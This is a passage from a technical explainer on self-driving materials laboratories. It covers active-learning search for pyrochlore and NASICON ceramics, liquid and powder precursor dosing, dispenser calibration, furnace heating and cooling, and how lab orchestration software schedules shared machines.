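D conducts less heat than E and is tougher, so D is the better choice if only these two properties matter. C and D form the front, because C is the better insulator and D is tougher. The algorithm leaves the choice between them to the engineer, who may want D next to the metal and C at the surface.

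A common measure of progress in active learning with a front is the hypervolume, the area between the front and a point that represents poor performance on both goals. If that point has a conductivity of 2.0 and a toughness of 0.8, C and D cover an area of 0.65. A new ceramic with a conductivity of 1.30 and a toughness of 1.6 would increase the area to 0.71, although it would have neither the lowest conductivity nor the highest toughness. The algorithm can choose the candidate with the largest expected increase in area.

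*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ada, a laboratory that makes palladium films, where researchers wanted high electrical conductivity and a low processing temperature. In a simulation built from experimental data, a hypervolume method took 100 steps to reach the same area that random sampling reached in 10,000 steps.

The alternative is to combine the goals into a weighted sum, which is simpler but fixes the compromise before anyone has seen the options. *Bgolearn* (2026), a paper on software for these searches, describes exploring such trade-offs in practice as often less straightforward than optimising one property. Each extra goal also needs a measurement, and some coating measurements are slow.

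### Adding physical models: the NASICON study

*Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that used weighted goals to find NASICONs, ceramics that conduct sodium ions and could serve as the solid electrolyte in a battery. The search is much like one for a new zirconate. Several metals can share the same positions in the crystal, as the rare earths do in a pyrochlore, and a new mixture may form the wrong structure, or the right one mixed with impurities.

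They argue that a standard Gaussian process suits small adjustments to a known material better than a wide search. Its usual kernels assume that a property varies about equally smoothly everywhere, but a slight change in composition can make the desired crystal disappear. Such a model can also need many measurements before it becomes useful. Their results do not include a direct comparison of the two approaches, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

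Their method assigns each composition a cost, and the lowest total wins. Each part is zero, or close to it, for a composition that meets the goal and rises as the composition moves away from it. The first three parts come from existing knowledge, and the last two from the laboratory's own results:

| Part of the cost | What raises it | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The material is likely to separate into other compounds | 3,881 calculated and 524 experimentally confirmed compositions |
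| Size mismatch | The metal ions differ too much in radius | The 524 confirmed compositions |
| Ionic conductivity | Ion sizes or sodium content lie outside the range typical of good conductors | 484 published measurements |
| Impurities | The mixture contains more of an element that went into an impurity last time | The previous sample |
| Crystal dimensions | The predicted dimensions differ from those of the NASICON that formed | The previous sample |

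The information about the previous sample comes from X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystal structures from the angles at which they scatter X-rays. A genetic algorithm searched for compositions with a low total cost. In each generation, it kept the 30 best compositions, combined them into 30 new ones and added 40 random ones. After four generations, another algorithm made fine adjustments. Unlike expected improvement, the cost is no lower for compositions with uncertain predictions. Exploration comes from the random candidates and from generous limits on stability and size mismatch.

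One test began with equal amounts of hafnium, zirconium and germanium, chosen because their ions differ so much in size that they were likely to separate. About 53 per cent of the product by weight was NASICON, and the impurities contained germanium and zirconium. The algorithm's penalty for impurities was a reason to use less of both, while the crystal dimensions were a reason to use more zirconium and hafnium. The algorithm cut germanium from 0.67 to 0.11 atoms per formula unit and raised zirconium from 0.67 to 0.89, which produced a second sample of pure NASICON.

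The main campaign was harder. Rendy and colleagues ran it in the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with mixtures of at least three metals. Of the 62 first attempts, 24 produced some NASICON and 12 produced it as the main component. They selected 16 of the 24 compositions for redesign. Purity improved or held steady in 11 and fell in three, while the other two did not form the intended NASICON.

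Of all 78 samples, 23 were mainly NASICON, and 18 of those lay in or near the range where the model predicted high ionic conductivity. The success rate was much higher in the second round, but much of the difference arose because that round included only compositions that had already produced some NASICON.

The 18 candidates are promising but not proven conductors. The team measured the conductivity of six samples. Three were in or near the target range, with total conductivities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.01 millisiemens per centimetre. The three outside it gave 0.01 to 0.06. The model therefore correctly identified two good materials and wrongly identified a third. People had to press and sinter the powders before these measurements. The loop learned from X-ray diffraction data and received no conductivity results.

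Improving purity could also move a material away from the target range for conductivity. In a mixture of tin, zirconium, indium and titanium, one redesign raised the purity score from about 0.53 to 0.81, where 1 means negligible impurities, but put the composition well outside that range. The algorithm still chose it because the weights for purity and conductivity had been set beforehand.

The stability model performed better. When the team checked it against 281 attempted compositions, 90 per cent of those it rated most stable had formed mainly NASICON, compared with 37 to 40 per cent of those with intermediate ratings and none of those beyond the limit the team had set. A search for pyrochlores could use the radius rule in a similar way, penalising mixtures likely to become defect fluorite and adjusting the boundary as diffraction results come in.

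### How many experiments it saves

The usual measure of how much active learning helps is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number active learning needs. Adesiji and colleagues found a median factor of 6 in published work on self-driving laboratories, where the reference method was most often random choice. The factor tended to be larger in problems with more variables.

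Random choice is easier to beat for some targets than for others. After n random experiments, the best result has an even chance of ranking in the top 1 − 0.5^(1/n) of all candidates. Random choice therefore needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding a candidate in the top 1 per cent, however long the list is. A sixfold reduction would bring that to about 12. For the same chance of finding one in the top 0.01 per cent, random choice needs about 6,900.

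The share of a search space that a laboratory has tested is a poor measure of success. Maroulis and colleagues cite a successful search for polymers to protect enzymes from heat that tested about 0.1 per cent of the possibilities. But 69 random experiments from a list of a million would cover only 0.007 per cent and still have an even chance of finding a candidate in the top 1 per cent.

Physical comparisons are less common than replays. In one that Adesiji and colleagues describe, Bayesian optimisation found four times as many good perovskite films as Latin hypercube sampling did within 85 processing conditions. In another, an optimiser found a copper-antimony-sulphur catalyst 2.3 times as active as the best from random sampling. The largest reductions in the number of experiments come mainly from replays and simulations. In one replay of 2,121 catalyst compositions, the reduction was up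 to 20-fold.

A replay can make the method look better than it is, because the method can select only samples that somebody had already chosen to make. In one of the two sets of campaigns the Prior Labs researchers used, four of the five campaigns had followed a Bayesian optimiser's choices, which may favour similar algorithms.

The median of 6 probably overstates what a coatings laboratory would save. Only 40 per cent of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues examined reported a comparison, and groups have less reason to publish disappointing ones. An experienced chemist also does better than random choice, since the radius rule alone removes many poor candidates. *Bgolearn* adds that the advantage over random or grid searches is clearest when researchers tune the model and its settings carefully.

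Another measure compares the best results after the same number of experiments. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), two strategies that used information about crystal phases reached values 1.8 and 2 times those of random sampling after 100 rounds. They also did better in the long run than a strategy that sampled only where the model was least certain.

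Such a ratio is unlikely for the conductivity of zirconates, because it varies too little from one material to another. If the middle value on a list were 1.4 W/m·K and the lowest 0.9, even a perfect search would improve on the middle value by a factor of only about 1.6. The main benefit would be finding the low-conductivity materials sooner.

### What Nottingham has disclosed

In text reprinted by AZoRobotics, the University of Nottingham describes the laboratory as "guided by" active learning, and Attwood gives no further detail. The university does not say which model or acquisition function the team used, or whether the starting data came from its own experiments. The graph neural network connected to the centre's earlier apparatus may have chosen the new pyrochlores, but the university has not said so.

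The university also does not say how many rounds the search ran. The "several" candidates could all have come from a single ranking, in which case the team would have used a model to screen a list, and no result would have changed the next choice. The university has not given the number of compositions on the list, the metals in the chosen ones or their measured conductivities. A table of predicted and measured values for each candidate would show whether the model was accurate. The team could check whether the model saved any work by comparing its candidates with a few randomly chosen pyrochlores made in the same furnace.

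## Measuring and mixing the liquid ingredients

After an algorithm chooses a composition, the Nottingham laboratory makes the material from liquids rather than the dry powders used for most oxide ceramics. The main advantage of a liquid is that its metals start out close together.

Gadolinium zirconate made from powders starts as separate grains of gadolinium oxide and zirconium oxide. A grain one micrometre across is roughly 3,000 metal atoms wide, and atoms have to move through the solid before the composition is even. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance, so a distance 1,000 times shorter takes about a millionth of the time. In a solution, the two metals are already mixed at the molecular scale.

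Liquids are also easier than powders for machines to handle. A pump can push any of them through a tube, and a little stirring mixes them, whereas powders clump, stick and flow at different rates.

### From dissolved salts to an oxide

Nitrates are a common starting point because they dissolve well in water and turn into oxides when hot. The laboratory keeps a stock solution of each metal, and the dispenser combines them in the right proportions. Heating first drives off the water and leaves a solid mixture of salts. At a few hundred degrees the salts decompose and release gases. Leaving out the water, the whole change for gadolinium zirconate is

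2Gd(NO₃)₃ + 2ZrO(NO₃)₂ → Gd₂Zr₂O₇ + 10NO₂ + 2½O₂

The oxide forms first as very small, imperfect crystals, and a hotter firing develops the final structure.

Drying can undo the mixing, because the less soluble salt crystallises first as water evaporates and leaves the remaining liquid richer in the other metal. Webber, Clemens and colleagues (2024) warn in *Review of the opportunities and limitations for powder-based high-throughput solid-state processing* that such unevenness can lead a laboratory to reject a good candidate. In an active-learning search, this error would also lead the model to lower its predictions for similar compositions.

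Chemists can prevent much of this by turning the liquid into a gel before it dries. In a sol-gel process, the dissolved metal compounds react to form tiny particles, which link into a network that holds the metals in place. The Pechini method uses citric acid to bind the metal ions and builds a polymer around them. Spray pyrolysis instead dries the solution as a mist in a hot chamber. Each droplet becomes a separate particle, so the metals can't drift further apart than the width of a droplet. Much the same happens when the Nottingham group feeds a precursor solution into its plasma spray.

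The solution route makes very little material, which is a practical drawback. If both stock solutions contain half a mole of metal per litre, mixing half a millilitre of each yields only 76 milligrams of gadolinium zirconate. Making a gram takes about 13 millilitres of the two solutions combined.

### Powders and the choice of precursor

In the powder route, a machine or a technician weighs out oxides or carbonates, grinds them together in a mill and heats the mixture. This route easily produces grams of material, enough to press into the pellets that many property measurements need. Webber and colleagues list several ways the composition can go wrong before the mixture is heated. Some powders take up moisture, so part of the measured weight is water. Others, such as titanium dioxide, pick up static charge from friction, which disturbs the balance's reading. Powder can also stick to a container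 and never reach the sample.

*Navigating phase diagram complexity to guide robotic inorganic materials synthesis* (Chen, Cross and colleagues, 2023) describes how ASTRAL, a robotic laboratory at Samsung in Massachusetts, handles powders. A robotic arm loads one of up to 63 dosing heads, each filled with a different powder, into a machine that dispenses by weight. No one model of dosing head could dispense every powder, so the team used three. A person still added and removed the steel milling balls, tipped the powder into crucibles and prepared the products for X-ray diffraction.

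One advantage of powders is that they can be weighed accurately. Webber and colleagues describe an automated system that dispenses powder to within 5 milligrams. A gram of gadolinium zirconate needs 595 milligrams of gadolinium oxide and 405 of zirconium oxide, so the error in each would be about 1 per cent, and many liquid dispensers would be no more accurate than that.

Specialists disagree about which route controls composition better. Chen and colleagues consider solutions easier to dose. Hinricher, Sokol and colleagues say in *Roadmap for High-Throughput Ceramic Materials Synthesis and Discovery for Batteries* (2026) that liquid routes are faster and cheaper but often control composition less tightly. This may be partly because they are concerned with lithium ceramics. Lithium evaporates readily at high temperature, so the composition can change even after perfect dosing. Gadolinium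 and zirconium oxides hardly evaporate in an ordinary furnace, so for pyrochlores the most important errors probably arise earlier, in the stock solutions and the dispenser.

Even perfectly weighed powders can give the wrong product. Chen and colleagues note that reactions begin where two grains touch, so three powders react in pairs. Their example is lithium barium borate, LiBaBO₃, which chemists would normally make from lithium carbonate, barium oxide and boron oxide. After the carbonate has decomposed, the whole reaction can release 336 millielectronvolts per atom, but the first pairs to react release about 300 of that by forming other borates. One likely pair of these by-products can release only 22 millielectronvolts per atom in forming LiBaBO₃, so the reaction stalls.

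The team made lithium borate (LiBO₂) separately and heated it with barium oxide. That single step releases 192 millielectronvolts per atom. X-ray diffraction showed a high-purity product, whereas the three-powder mixture showed no sign of the intended compound.

ASTRAL then tested the same reasoning on 35 materials in 224 reactions, using 28 precursors covering 27 elements. The precursors chosen by calculation produced the intended material in 32 of the 35 cases. In 15 cases, their product was at least 20 per cent purer than that of the usual precursors, including six cases in which only the calculated precursors worked. The two sets did about equally well in 16 cases, and the usual precursors did better in four. The US Department of Energy's *New Approach to Materials Synthesis* (2025) overstates the result by crediting the method with purer products for all 32.

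A solution avoids the problem of pairs because all the metals are mixed from the start. But the salts have to stay dissolved together, and they should decompose at similar temperatures. If one metal turns into oxide long before the other, the sample becomes a mixture of two fine powders and loses some of the advantage of starting with a liquid.

### Calibrating a dispenser by weighing

The usual way to check a dispenser is to deliver liquid onto a balance and convert its mass into a volume. ISO (2022), the international standards body, specifies weighing as the reference method for pipettes and similar instruments. In its simplest form, the calculation is

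V = (m + e)/ρ

where m is the increase on the balance, e is the mass that evaporated before the reading and ρ is the liquid's density. In a technical report, ISO (2023) adds smaller corrections for air pressure and for the expansion of the instrument as it warms.

Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling*, give a worked case. They turned a consumer 3D printer into a liquid handler for about $1,400, with a motor that presses the button of an ordinary laboratory pipette. The longer the motor runs, the more liquid the pipette delivers. Their first timings delivered 8 to 59 per cent too much. After weighing, they settled on 0.256 seconds plus 0.098 seconds for every 100 microlitres, and tested the new rule with water over three days:

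| Volume set (µL) | Mean delivered (µL) | Scatter of single doses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 103.2 | 7.9% |
| 200 | 200.2 | 4.5% |
| 500 | 498.6 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 987.9 | 1.1% |

Without the correction for evaporation, the mean for the smallest dose, 100 microlitres, would have been 96.8. The correction turned a shortfall of about 3 per cent into an excess of about 3 per cent. Water evaporated from the plate at 1.6 to 1.8 milligrams a minute, so a few minutes between readings were enough to hide the excess.

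The table also leaves out some failures. The team repeated and replaced four doses from the second day. One had delivered nothing, one was short, and two had used washed tips that still held drops of water. The scatter excludes these four doses out of 64, so it describes the dispenser only when it worked properly. In an unattended laboratory, a missing dose would produce a ceramic without one of its metals.

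An accurate dispenser delivers the right volume on average, while a repeatable one delivers nearly the same volume every time, even if that volume is wrong. Calibration corrects the average but does little to reduce the scatter. In *PANDA* (2024), which describes a self-driving laboratory for polymer films, a simple linear correction cut the typical error from 7.8 to 2.8 microlitres, while the scatter stayed at about 2.3 microlitres.

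The two kinds of error combine as

total² = systematic² + random²

so the systematic part fell from about 7.5 microlitres to 1.6. After that, random error made up most of what remained, and a second calibration would have gained little.

The easiest way to reduce random error is to dispense larger doses. In the data from Ayeche and colleagues, a single dose of 1,000 microlitres varied by about 11 microlitres, while ten doses of 100 microlitres would vary by about 26 microlitres in total, even if their errors were independent. At 10 millilitres, the robotic pipette in *RoboCulture* (2025), a platform for biology experiments, had a systematic error of only 0.09 per cent and a random error of 0.10 per cent. A ceramics laboratory benefits from this because it has to dispense millilitres anyway to make grams of product.

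### Liquids that behave differently from water

A calibration with water can fail for a metal-salt solution, most simply because the two liquids have different densities. If a solution weighs 1.15 grams per millilitre and a technician divides its mass by the density of water, the calculated volume will be 15 per cent too high. Measuring the density of each stock solution removes this error.

A more viscous liquid flows more slowly, so a valve that opens for a fixed time releases less of it. A pipette can also lose accuracy if the motor moves before a viscous liquid has finished rising into the tip, or if a film of the liquid stays on the wall.

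Surface tension decides whether the last drop falls. A drop hangs from a nozzle until its weight exceeds the pull around the rim:

mg = 2πrγ

Here m is the mass of the drop, g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the radius of the nozzle and γ is the surface tension. For water and a nozzle one millimetre wide, the limit is about 23 microlitres. A 20-microlitre drop can stay on the nozzle after one dose and fall with the next. Its volume is 2 per cent of a one-millilitre dose but 20 per cent of a 100-microlitre dose.

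Bubbles are harder to correct for because they come and go. A bubble takes the place of liquid, and part of the pump's stroke goes into compressing it. The gas then expands and can force out liquid after the dose should have ended.

AZoRobotics reported that the Nottingham team calibrated its tool with different liquids. Because of these effects, the team could not have learned from water alone how the tool would handle a concentrated salt solution.

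An algorithm can help find good settings for a difficult liquid. Tamura, Taketa and colleagues (2025), in *Seamless integration of legacy robotic systems into a self-driving laboratory via NIMO*, used Bayesian optimisation to tune a dispenser that shoots out 100-nanolitre droplets. Their software, NIMO, links such algorithms to older robots by exchanging files. For each test, the machine put five droplets on water-sensitive paper and a camera measured their width. The target was an average width of 2.4 millimetres, and a splashed droplet counted as zero.

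The algorithm could change the pressure, how long the valve stayed open, and the concentration (0 to 25 per cent) of polyethylene glycol, a thickener. There were 2,860 possible combinations, and each test took about three minutes. After 10 random tests, the algorithm chose another 220. It reached the target in fewer tests than a separate run of 230 random tests, and found many more combinations close to the target.

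Spot size depended more on the liquid than on the settings. Thicker solutions left smaller spots, while pressure had almost no effect. The valve's opening time had little effect overall, but with plain water, longer opening times tended to give larger spots.

This is encouraging as a demonstration of the software, but less so as a method for mixing ceramics. The algorithm could hit the target by choosing a thinner liquid, but a ceramic containing zirconium requires the zirconium solution, however thick it is. Spot width is also a poor substitute for volume, since a thin liquid may spread further, and the team did not weigh the droplets. A better experiment for precursor solutions would keep the liquid fixed and adjust the valve until the balance showed the right mass.

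### From a dispensing error to a different ceramic

The amount of metal in a dose is its concentration multiplied by its volume. For gadolinium zirconate, the ratio of the metals is therefore

Gd/Zr = (c₁V₁)/(c₂V₂)

where c₁ and V₁ belong to the gadolinium solution and c₂ and V₂ to the zirconium solution. The ratio should be 1. If the dispenser delivers 2 per cent too much gadolinium solution and 2 per cent too little zirconium solution, it becomes 1.02/0.98, or about 1.04. If it delivers 2 per cent too much of both, the errors cancel and the only effect is slightly more ceramic. What matters for composition is how differently the dispenser treats the two liquids, and a test with one liquid can't reveal that.

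Errors in the concentrations of the stock solutions multiply with these. If the gadolinium solution is also 1 per cent too strong and the zirconium solution 1 per cent too weak, the ratio rises to 1.06. If all four errors were random and independent, they would partly cancel, and the ratio would typically be off by about 3 per cent.

Concentration errors are easy to make because many metal salts hold water in their crystals. Gadolinium nitrate normally has six water molecules for each gadolinium atom. If a batch has dried out and has only five, each gram contains 4 per cent more gadolinium than expected from the label. Unlike a random dispensing error, this one affects every sample from the bottle in the same direction, so repeating the experiment does not reveal it. Chemists can detect it by drying and firing a weighed portion of the solution, then weighing the oxide. Evaporation from an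 open bottle slowly causes a similar error, so the bottles in ASTRAL's liquid handler have caps that a needle can pierce.

A ratio of 1.04 would probably not ruin gadolinium zirconate. Its crystal can take in some extra gadolinium, which would occupy about 2 per cent of the zirconium sites and give a formula close to Gd₂.₀₄Zr₁.₉₆O₆.₉₈. The oxygen content falls slightly because gadolinium ions carry a lower charge than the zirconium ions they replace. The substitution also adds disorder to a compound that already lies near the boundary between pyrochlore and defect fluorite, so it could slightly favour defect fluorite, the disordered form. If the crystal could not take in any excess, the surplus would remain as a second phase of gadolinium oxide, making up about 2.4 per cent of the sample by weight.

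Some ceramics require much greater accuracy. According to Webber and colleagues, capacitor makers have to keep the ratio of barium to titanium in barium titanate within 0.0007 of its target, a tolerance nearly 60 times smaller than the error in this example. Webber and colleagues also cite a bismuth-based ceramic in which a deviation of 0.1 per cent in bismuth changed the structure of the grains and the material's response to an electric field. Thermal conductivity is probably less sensitive to such small changes.

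An error of this size is tolerable in a search among mixed rare earths if the doses are large. In an equal mixture of two rare earths, a 4 per cent error in their ratio changes each one's share by only one percentage point, while neighbouring candidates differ by 5 or 10 points. Small doses are more sensitive to error. If a rare earth makes up 5 per cent of a millilitre, its dose is 50 microlitres, and one stray 20-microlitre drop would raise its share to almost 7 per cent.

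### Weighing every dose

If a laboratory weighs each dose as it makes the sample, it does not have to rely on its last calibration. Hashimoto, Muramoto and colleagues built a system that does this at Tohoku University in Japan, and they describe it in *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026). Two robotic arms each hold an electric pipette and dispense into a container on a balance. An AI agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash writes the control code, and the researchers can check the planned steps before the machines run them.

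In ten repeats at a setting of 5 millilitres, the pipettes delivered an average of 4.80 ± 0.14 grams of one solution and 4.51 ± 0.12 grams of the other. The difference comes partly from density, and possibly also from pipette errors or leaking tips. Separating these causes would require measuring the densities as well. The scatter is just under 3 per cent for each solution, so if the errors were independent, their ratio would vary by about 4 per cent, as much as in the gadolinium example.

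However, the error matters much less when the researchers record the mass of each dose. They can then calculate the composition they made, and an active-learning model could use that composition instead of the requested one. If they also express concentration as metal per gram of solution, they don't need the density.

Dispensing speed is worth recording as well as volume and mass. Hashimoto and colleagues made ZIF-8, a porous compound of zinc and an organic molecule, and dispensed the second solution at about 1, 3.5 or 11 millilitres a second. They made three samples at each speed, alternating between speeds so that a gradual change in the solutions could not explain the result. Suspensions made at different speeds settled to clearly different heights. In further syntheses, slower dispensing gave larger particles, but X-ray diffraction showed the same compound each time. The crystallites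 measured 25 to 36 nanometres, with no consistent trend across speeds. The particles are probably clusters of these crystallites, so speed seems to have changed how they clumped together.

The team followed a published recipe, which specifies only that one solution "was slowly added" to the other. Different people would do this at different speeds, and there is no general rule for choosing one, because other studies of ZIF-8 have found the opposite trend under different conditions. Speed should matter less for compatible metal nitrates, which stay dissolved when mixed, than for ZIF-8, which forms as soon as its two solutions meet. In a sol-gel or precipitation process, solids begin to form during mixing, so a laboratory would need to record the dispensing speed as well as the dose.

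## Moving samples through the furnace

After the dispenser has mixed the liquids, a robotic arm has to carry them to a furnace and bring back a solid. The university's announcement does not give a heating schedule or describe how the arms hold a crucible, the small heat-resistant pot that contains a sample. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which made the NASICONs, has published much more about this step. It starts from powders instead of liquids, but once a sample is in its crucible, both kinds of ceramics laboratory face much the same problems.

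### Picking up and loading

The simplest way to guide an arm is to teach it fixed positions, called waypoints. A person moves the arm to each position once, the controller stores the joint angles, and the arm then repeats them. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes the A-Lab's arms as working this way. The method works only if nothing has moved since the positions were taught. If someone has nudged a rack by 5 mm, the gripper closes beside the crucible or knocks it over.

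Moving samples into a furnace is harder because the arm has to reach inside without exposing its motors and wiring to the heat. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the A-Lab in which the arm uses a long stainless-steel handle to put a rack of crucibles into the chamber. The longer the handle, the further an error in the wrist's angle moves the rack. With a 30 cm handle, an error of one degree moves it by about 5 mm.

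A camera can correct for objects that have moved. *Multi-Tool Robotics Enables In-Situ Sample Manipulation for Time-Resolved Synchrotron Measurements* (2026) describes an arm that takes samples from a storage rack to a heating stage and into an X-ray beam. A camera on the arm looks for printed square tags, whose apparent size gives their distance:

Z = fW/w

W is the tag's real width, w is its width in the image in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 20 mm tag that appears 100 pixels wide is 200 mm away. A one-pixel error in the width changes the calculated distance by 2 mm, whereas a one-pixel error in the tag's position shifts it sideways by only 0.2 mm. Halving the camera's distance from the tag cuts the distance error to about 0.5 mm. A printed tag would not survive inside a furnace, so a ceramics laboratory would have to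 put it on the frame outside and measure the chamber's position from there.

The arm also needs a path that avoids the other equipment. The X-ray team gave its planning software a simplified solid shape for each piece of hardware, and the software rejects any movement that would pass through one. Around a furnace, these shapes have to be updated during the run, because the open door fills space that was free when it was closed.

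A wet sample can also spill while a robot arm carries it. When the arm speeds up or slows down, the surface of the liquid tilts at an angle whose tangent is the arm's acceleration divided by that of gravity. At 1 metre per second squared, the liquid in a crucible 40 mm wide rises about 2 mm at one side, and waves can take it higher. The A-Lab avoids spills by drying its slurries at 80 °C before the arm moves them to a furnace.

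Before collecting data, Walters and colleagues ran every sample-handling device at least 25 times. This is a sensible way to find gross errors, but a device that works 25 times in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Heating and holding

Rendy and colleagues published the full heating schedule for their NASICON samples. Starting from 25 °C, it takes almost 17 hours before cooling begins:

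| Stage | Rate | Time |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25 to 300 °C | 2 °C/min | 2 h 18 min |
| 300 to 1,100 °C | 5 °C/min | 2 h 40 min |
| Hold at 1,100 °C | – | 12 h |
| Total | | 16 h 58 min |

The slow first stage probably gives water and gases time to escape. Making one gram of gadolinium zirconate from dry gadolinium and zirconium nitrates releases about 20 millimoles of nitrogen dioxide and oxygen, which would fill almost a litre at 300 °C. If the gas escapes too quickly, it can throw material out of the crucible and into neighbouring ones. When the decomposition spans 100 °C, heating at 2 °C per minute spreads the release over 50 minutes, compared with 20 minutes at 5 °C per minute. Some nitrates are still decomposing well above 300 °C, so a nitrate recipe may need a longer slow stage than the A-Lab's.

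Evaporation of the ingredients also changes the composition. Rendy and colleagues added 10 per cent extra sodium carbonate by weight to replace the sodium that their samples lose when heated. Fei and colleagues, whose newer system makes lithium chlorides, clamp a metal lid on each crucible to reduce both evaporation and contamination by vapour from other samples. They also limit the furnace temperature an algorithm can set, because chloride vapour can damage the equipment that purifies the surrounding gas. A zirconate doesn't need such a lid, and a tight one would be a mistake on a nitrate sample that releases a litre of gas.

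The crucible can contaminate the sample. The NASICON study used alumina crucibles, which are cheap and withstand high temperatures. They are riskier for rare-earth zirconates, because the reaction that can consume the alumina layer under a coating can also occur where a hot sample touches the crucible wall.

The furnace may also not get hot enough for the reaction. Walters and colleagues heated pairs of powders and chose the temperature by Tammann's rule, a rule of thumb that sets it at two-thirds of the lower melting point. Yttrium oxide melts at 2,440 °C and zirconium oxide at 2,715 °C, so the rule gives 1,500 to 1,600 °C, depending on whether the calculation uses kelvins or degrees Celsius. The A-Lab's limit for these experiments was 1,100 °C. Starting from a solution, as Nottingham does, makes a lower temperature more practical.

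During the run, the software needs both the temperature it requested and the temperature the furnace has reached. The A-Lab records a thermocouple reading about once a minute. If a heating element fails and the chamber stalls at 800 °C, the record shows that the furnace didn't follow its schedule. Without that record, an active-learning model would treat an underfired sample's poor result as evidence against its composition and steer the search away from it.

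### Cooling and retrieval

Ceramics crack when one part cools and shrinks faster than another. The largest stress at the surface is about

σ = EαΔT/(1 − ν)

where E is the stiffness of the material, α is its thermal expansion, ΔT is the temperature difference between the surface and the interior, and ν is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched. For dense alumina this comes to about 4 megapascals per degree. A surface 75 °C cooler than the interior is therefore under a tension of about 300 megapascals, close to what good alumina can withstand. Moving air cools a crucible too gently to produce the full difference between furnace and room, but cold metal gripping a hot crucible can cool one spot very quickly. Opening the door at full heat would also strain the furnace lining and expose the arm.

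The A-Lab's furnaces stay closed until they have cooled to 300 °C, when the doors open automatically to speed up the remaining cooling. In the newer system, the arm removes the rack only after the temperature has fallen to 100 °C.

The cooling rate can also affect the material. In gadolinium zirconate, the atoms take time at high temperature to settle into the regular pyrochlore pattern, and fast cooling can preserve disorder from a hotter state. Two samples of the same composition could therefore conduct heat differently if one cooled faster because it was nearer the furnace door.

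A furnace without a fan can slow its cooling by leaving the heaters partly on, but it can't go faster than it naturally loses heat. The A-Lab has not published a cooling time for the NASICON schedule, though a rough estimate is possible because both versions of the laboratory use the same model of box furnace. Chloride samples take an average of 21 hours per heating cycle. In a run at 450 °C, heating at 2 °C per minute and holding for 12 hours account for about 15.5 hours, which leaves 5.5 for cooling to 100 °C. If the furnace loses heat in proportion to how far it is above room temperature, the time to cool from T₁ to T₂ is

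t = τ ln[(T₁ − Tₐ)/(T₂ − Tₐ)]

where Tₐ is room temperature and τ is a constant for the furnace, here about 3.2 hours. Cooling from 1,100 to 300 °C would then take a little over 4 hours. The rate would fall from nearly 6 °C per minute at the start to about 1.5 at the end, so a program that asked for a steady 5 °C per minute would soon fall behind.

According to AZoRobotics, the Nottingham system controlled the cooling. This could mean that it regulated the cooling rate, or only that it waited for a safe temperature before opening the furnace. Waiting would protect the equipment but leave the sample's cooling rate uncontrolled.

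When the crucible comes out of the furnace, the sample may be stuck to it. To free the sample, the A-Lab adds an alumina ball 10 mm across, covers the crucible with a plastic cap and shakes it up and down until the ball knocks the material off the wall and breaks it into powder. This works only on brittle samples. Some of the 1,035 mixtures that Walters and colleagues heated came out liquid or like clay, and the robots could not handle them. The team recorded these as physical failures, separately from mixtures that had not reacted.

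That distinction is useful to a search algorithm because such failures tend to occur where an ingredient melts. Leaving them out would remove a particular kind of composition from the data, and the algorithm could then propose it again.

### Coordinating the machines

Laboratory machines rarely accept the same commands, so each needs a driver, a piece of code that turns a general instruction such as "open the door" into the signal that particular machine accepts. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs the A-Lab. At the time, the software controlled 28 devices of 16 types. Most were connected over a network and used several different protocols, while the box furnaces used serial cables.

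Older equipment may have no computer connection. *Orchestration of Heterogeneous Experimental Machines via ROS2 for Automated Bulk Intermetallic Synthesis* (Wang, Terashima and Takano, 2025) describes this problem in a system that melts metals with an electric arc. The team wired the power supply, vacuum pump and valves to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that switches such devices on and off and reads their sensors. A main program sends instructions to this controller, the balance, the robotic arm and the sliding rails. Researchers can change the experiment by editing a text file of steps, without changing the drivers.

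AlabOS stores an experiment as a graph of tasks, in which each task can start only after those before it have finished. For example, samples from one powder-dosing batch can be split among several heating runs, and different samples can follow different routes through the laboratory at the same time.

Different samples need the same machines at the same time, so AlabOS makes every task reserve what it needs. A heating task first reserves a furnace and the eight places inside it, then the robot arm. Once the samples are loaded, the task releases the arm and keeps the furnace. It reserves the arm again only to unload, so other samples can use the arm during the many hours of heating and cooling.

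The order in which the software reserves the furnace and the arm matters. If the arm picks up a crucible before the software has found it a place, and every furnace is full, the arm can't put the crucible down until a furnace is emptied, which only the arm can do. McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress (2026), in *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators*, prevent this kind of deadlock by checking that the sample is ready, then reserving a place in the heater, and only then the arm. Their laboratory, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes porous metal-organic compounds in heated blocks.

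Reservations prevent collisions but don't produce an efficient timetable. AlabOS serves requests in order of priority and then of arrival, which is simple and doesn't require estimating how long each task will take. McDannald and colleagues instead calculate a schedule that minimises the total time. Their software has to follow several rules: a heater block holds four samples, samples sharing a block must have the same temperature, and mixing must end within four minutes of the start of heating. The software took about 28 seconds to schedule 16 samples, and 1.4 seconds to fit in eight more when they arrived partway through. Because tasks run early or late, the laboratory keeps the calculated order but starts most steps when the previous one has finished, rather than at their scheduled times.

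It is easier to confirm that a step has finished than that it worked. In the arc-melting system, each machine reports that it is acting, on standby or in error, and the program moves on when all of them are on standby. However, an arm may also report standby after closing its gripper without picking up the sample. AlabOS keeps a database of every sample's position, but this also records where the arm should have put the sample.

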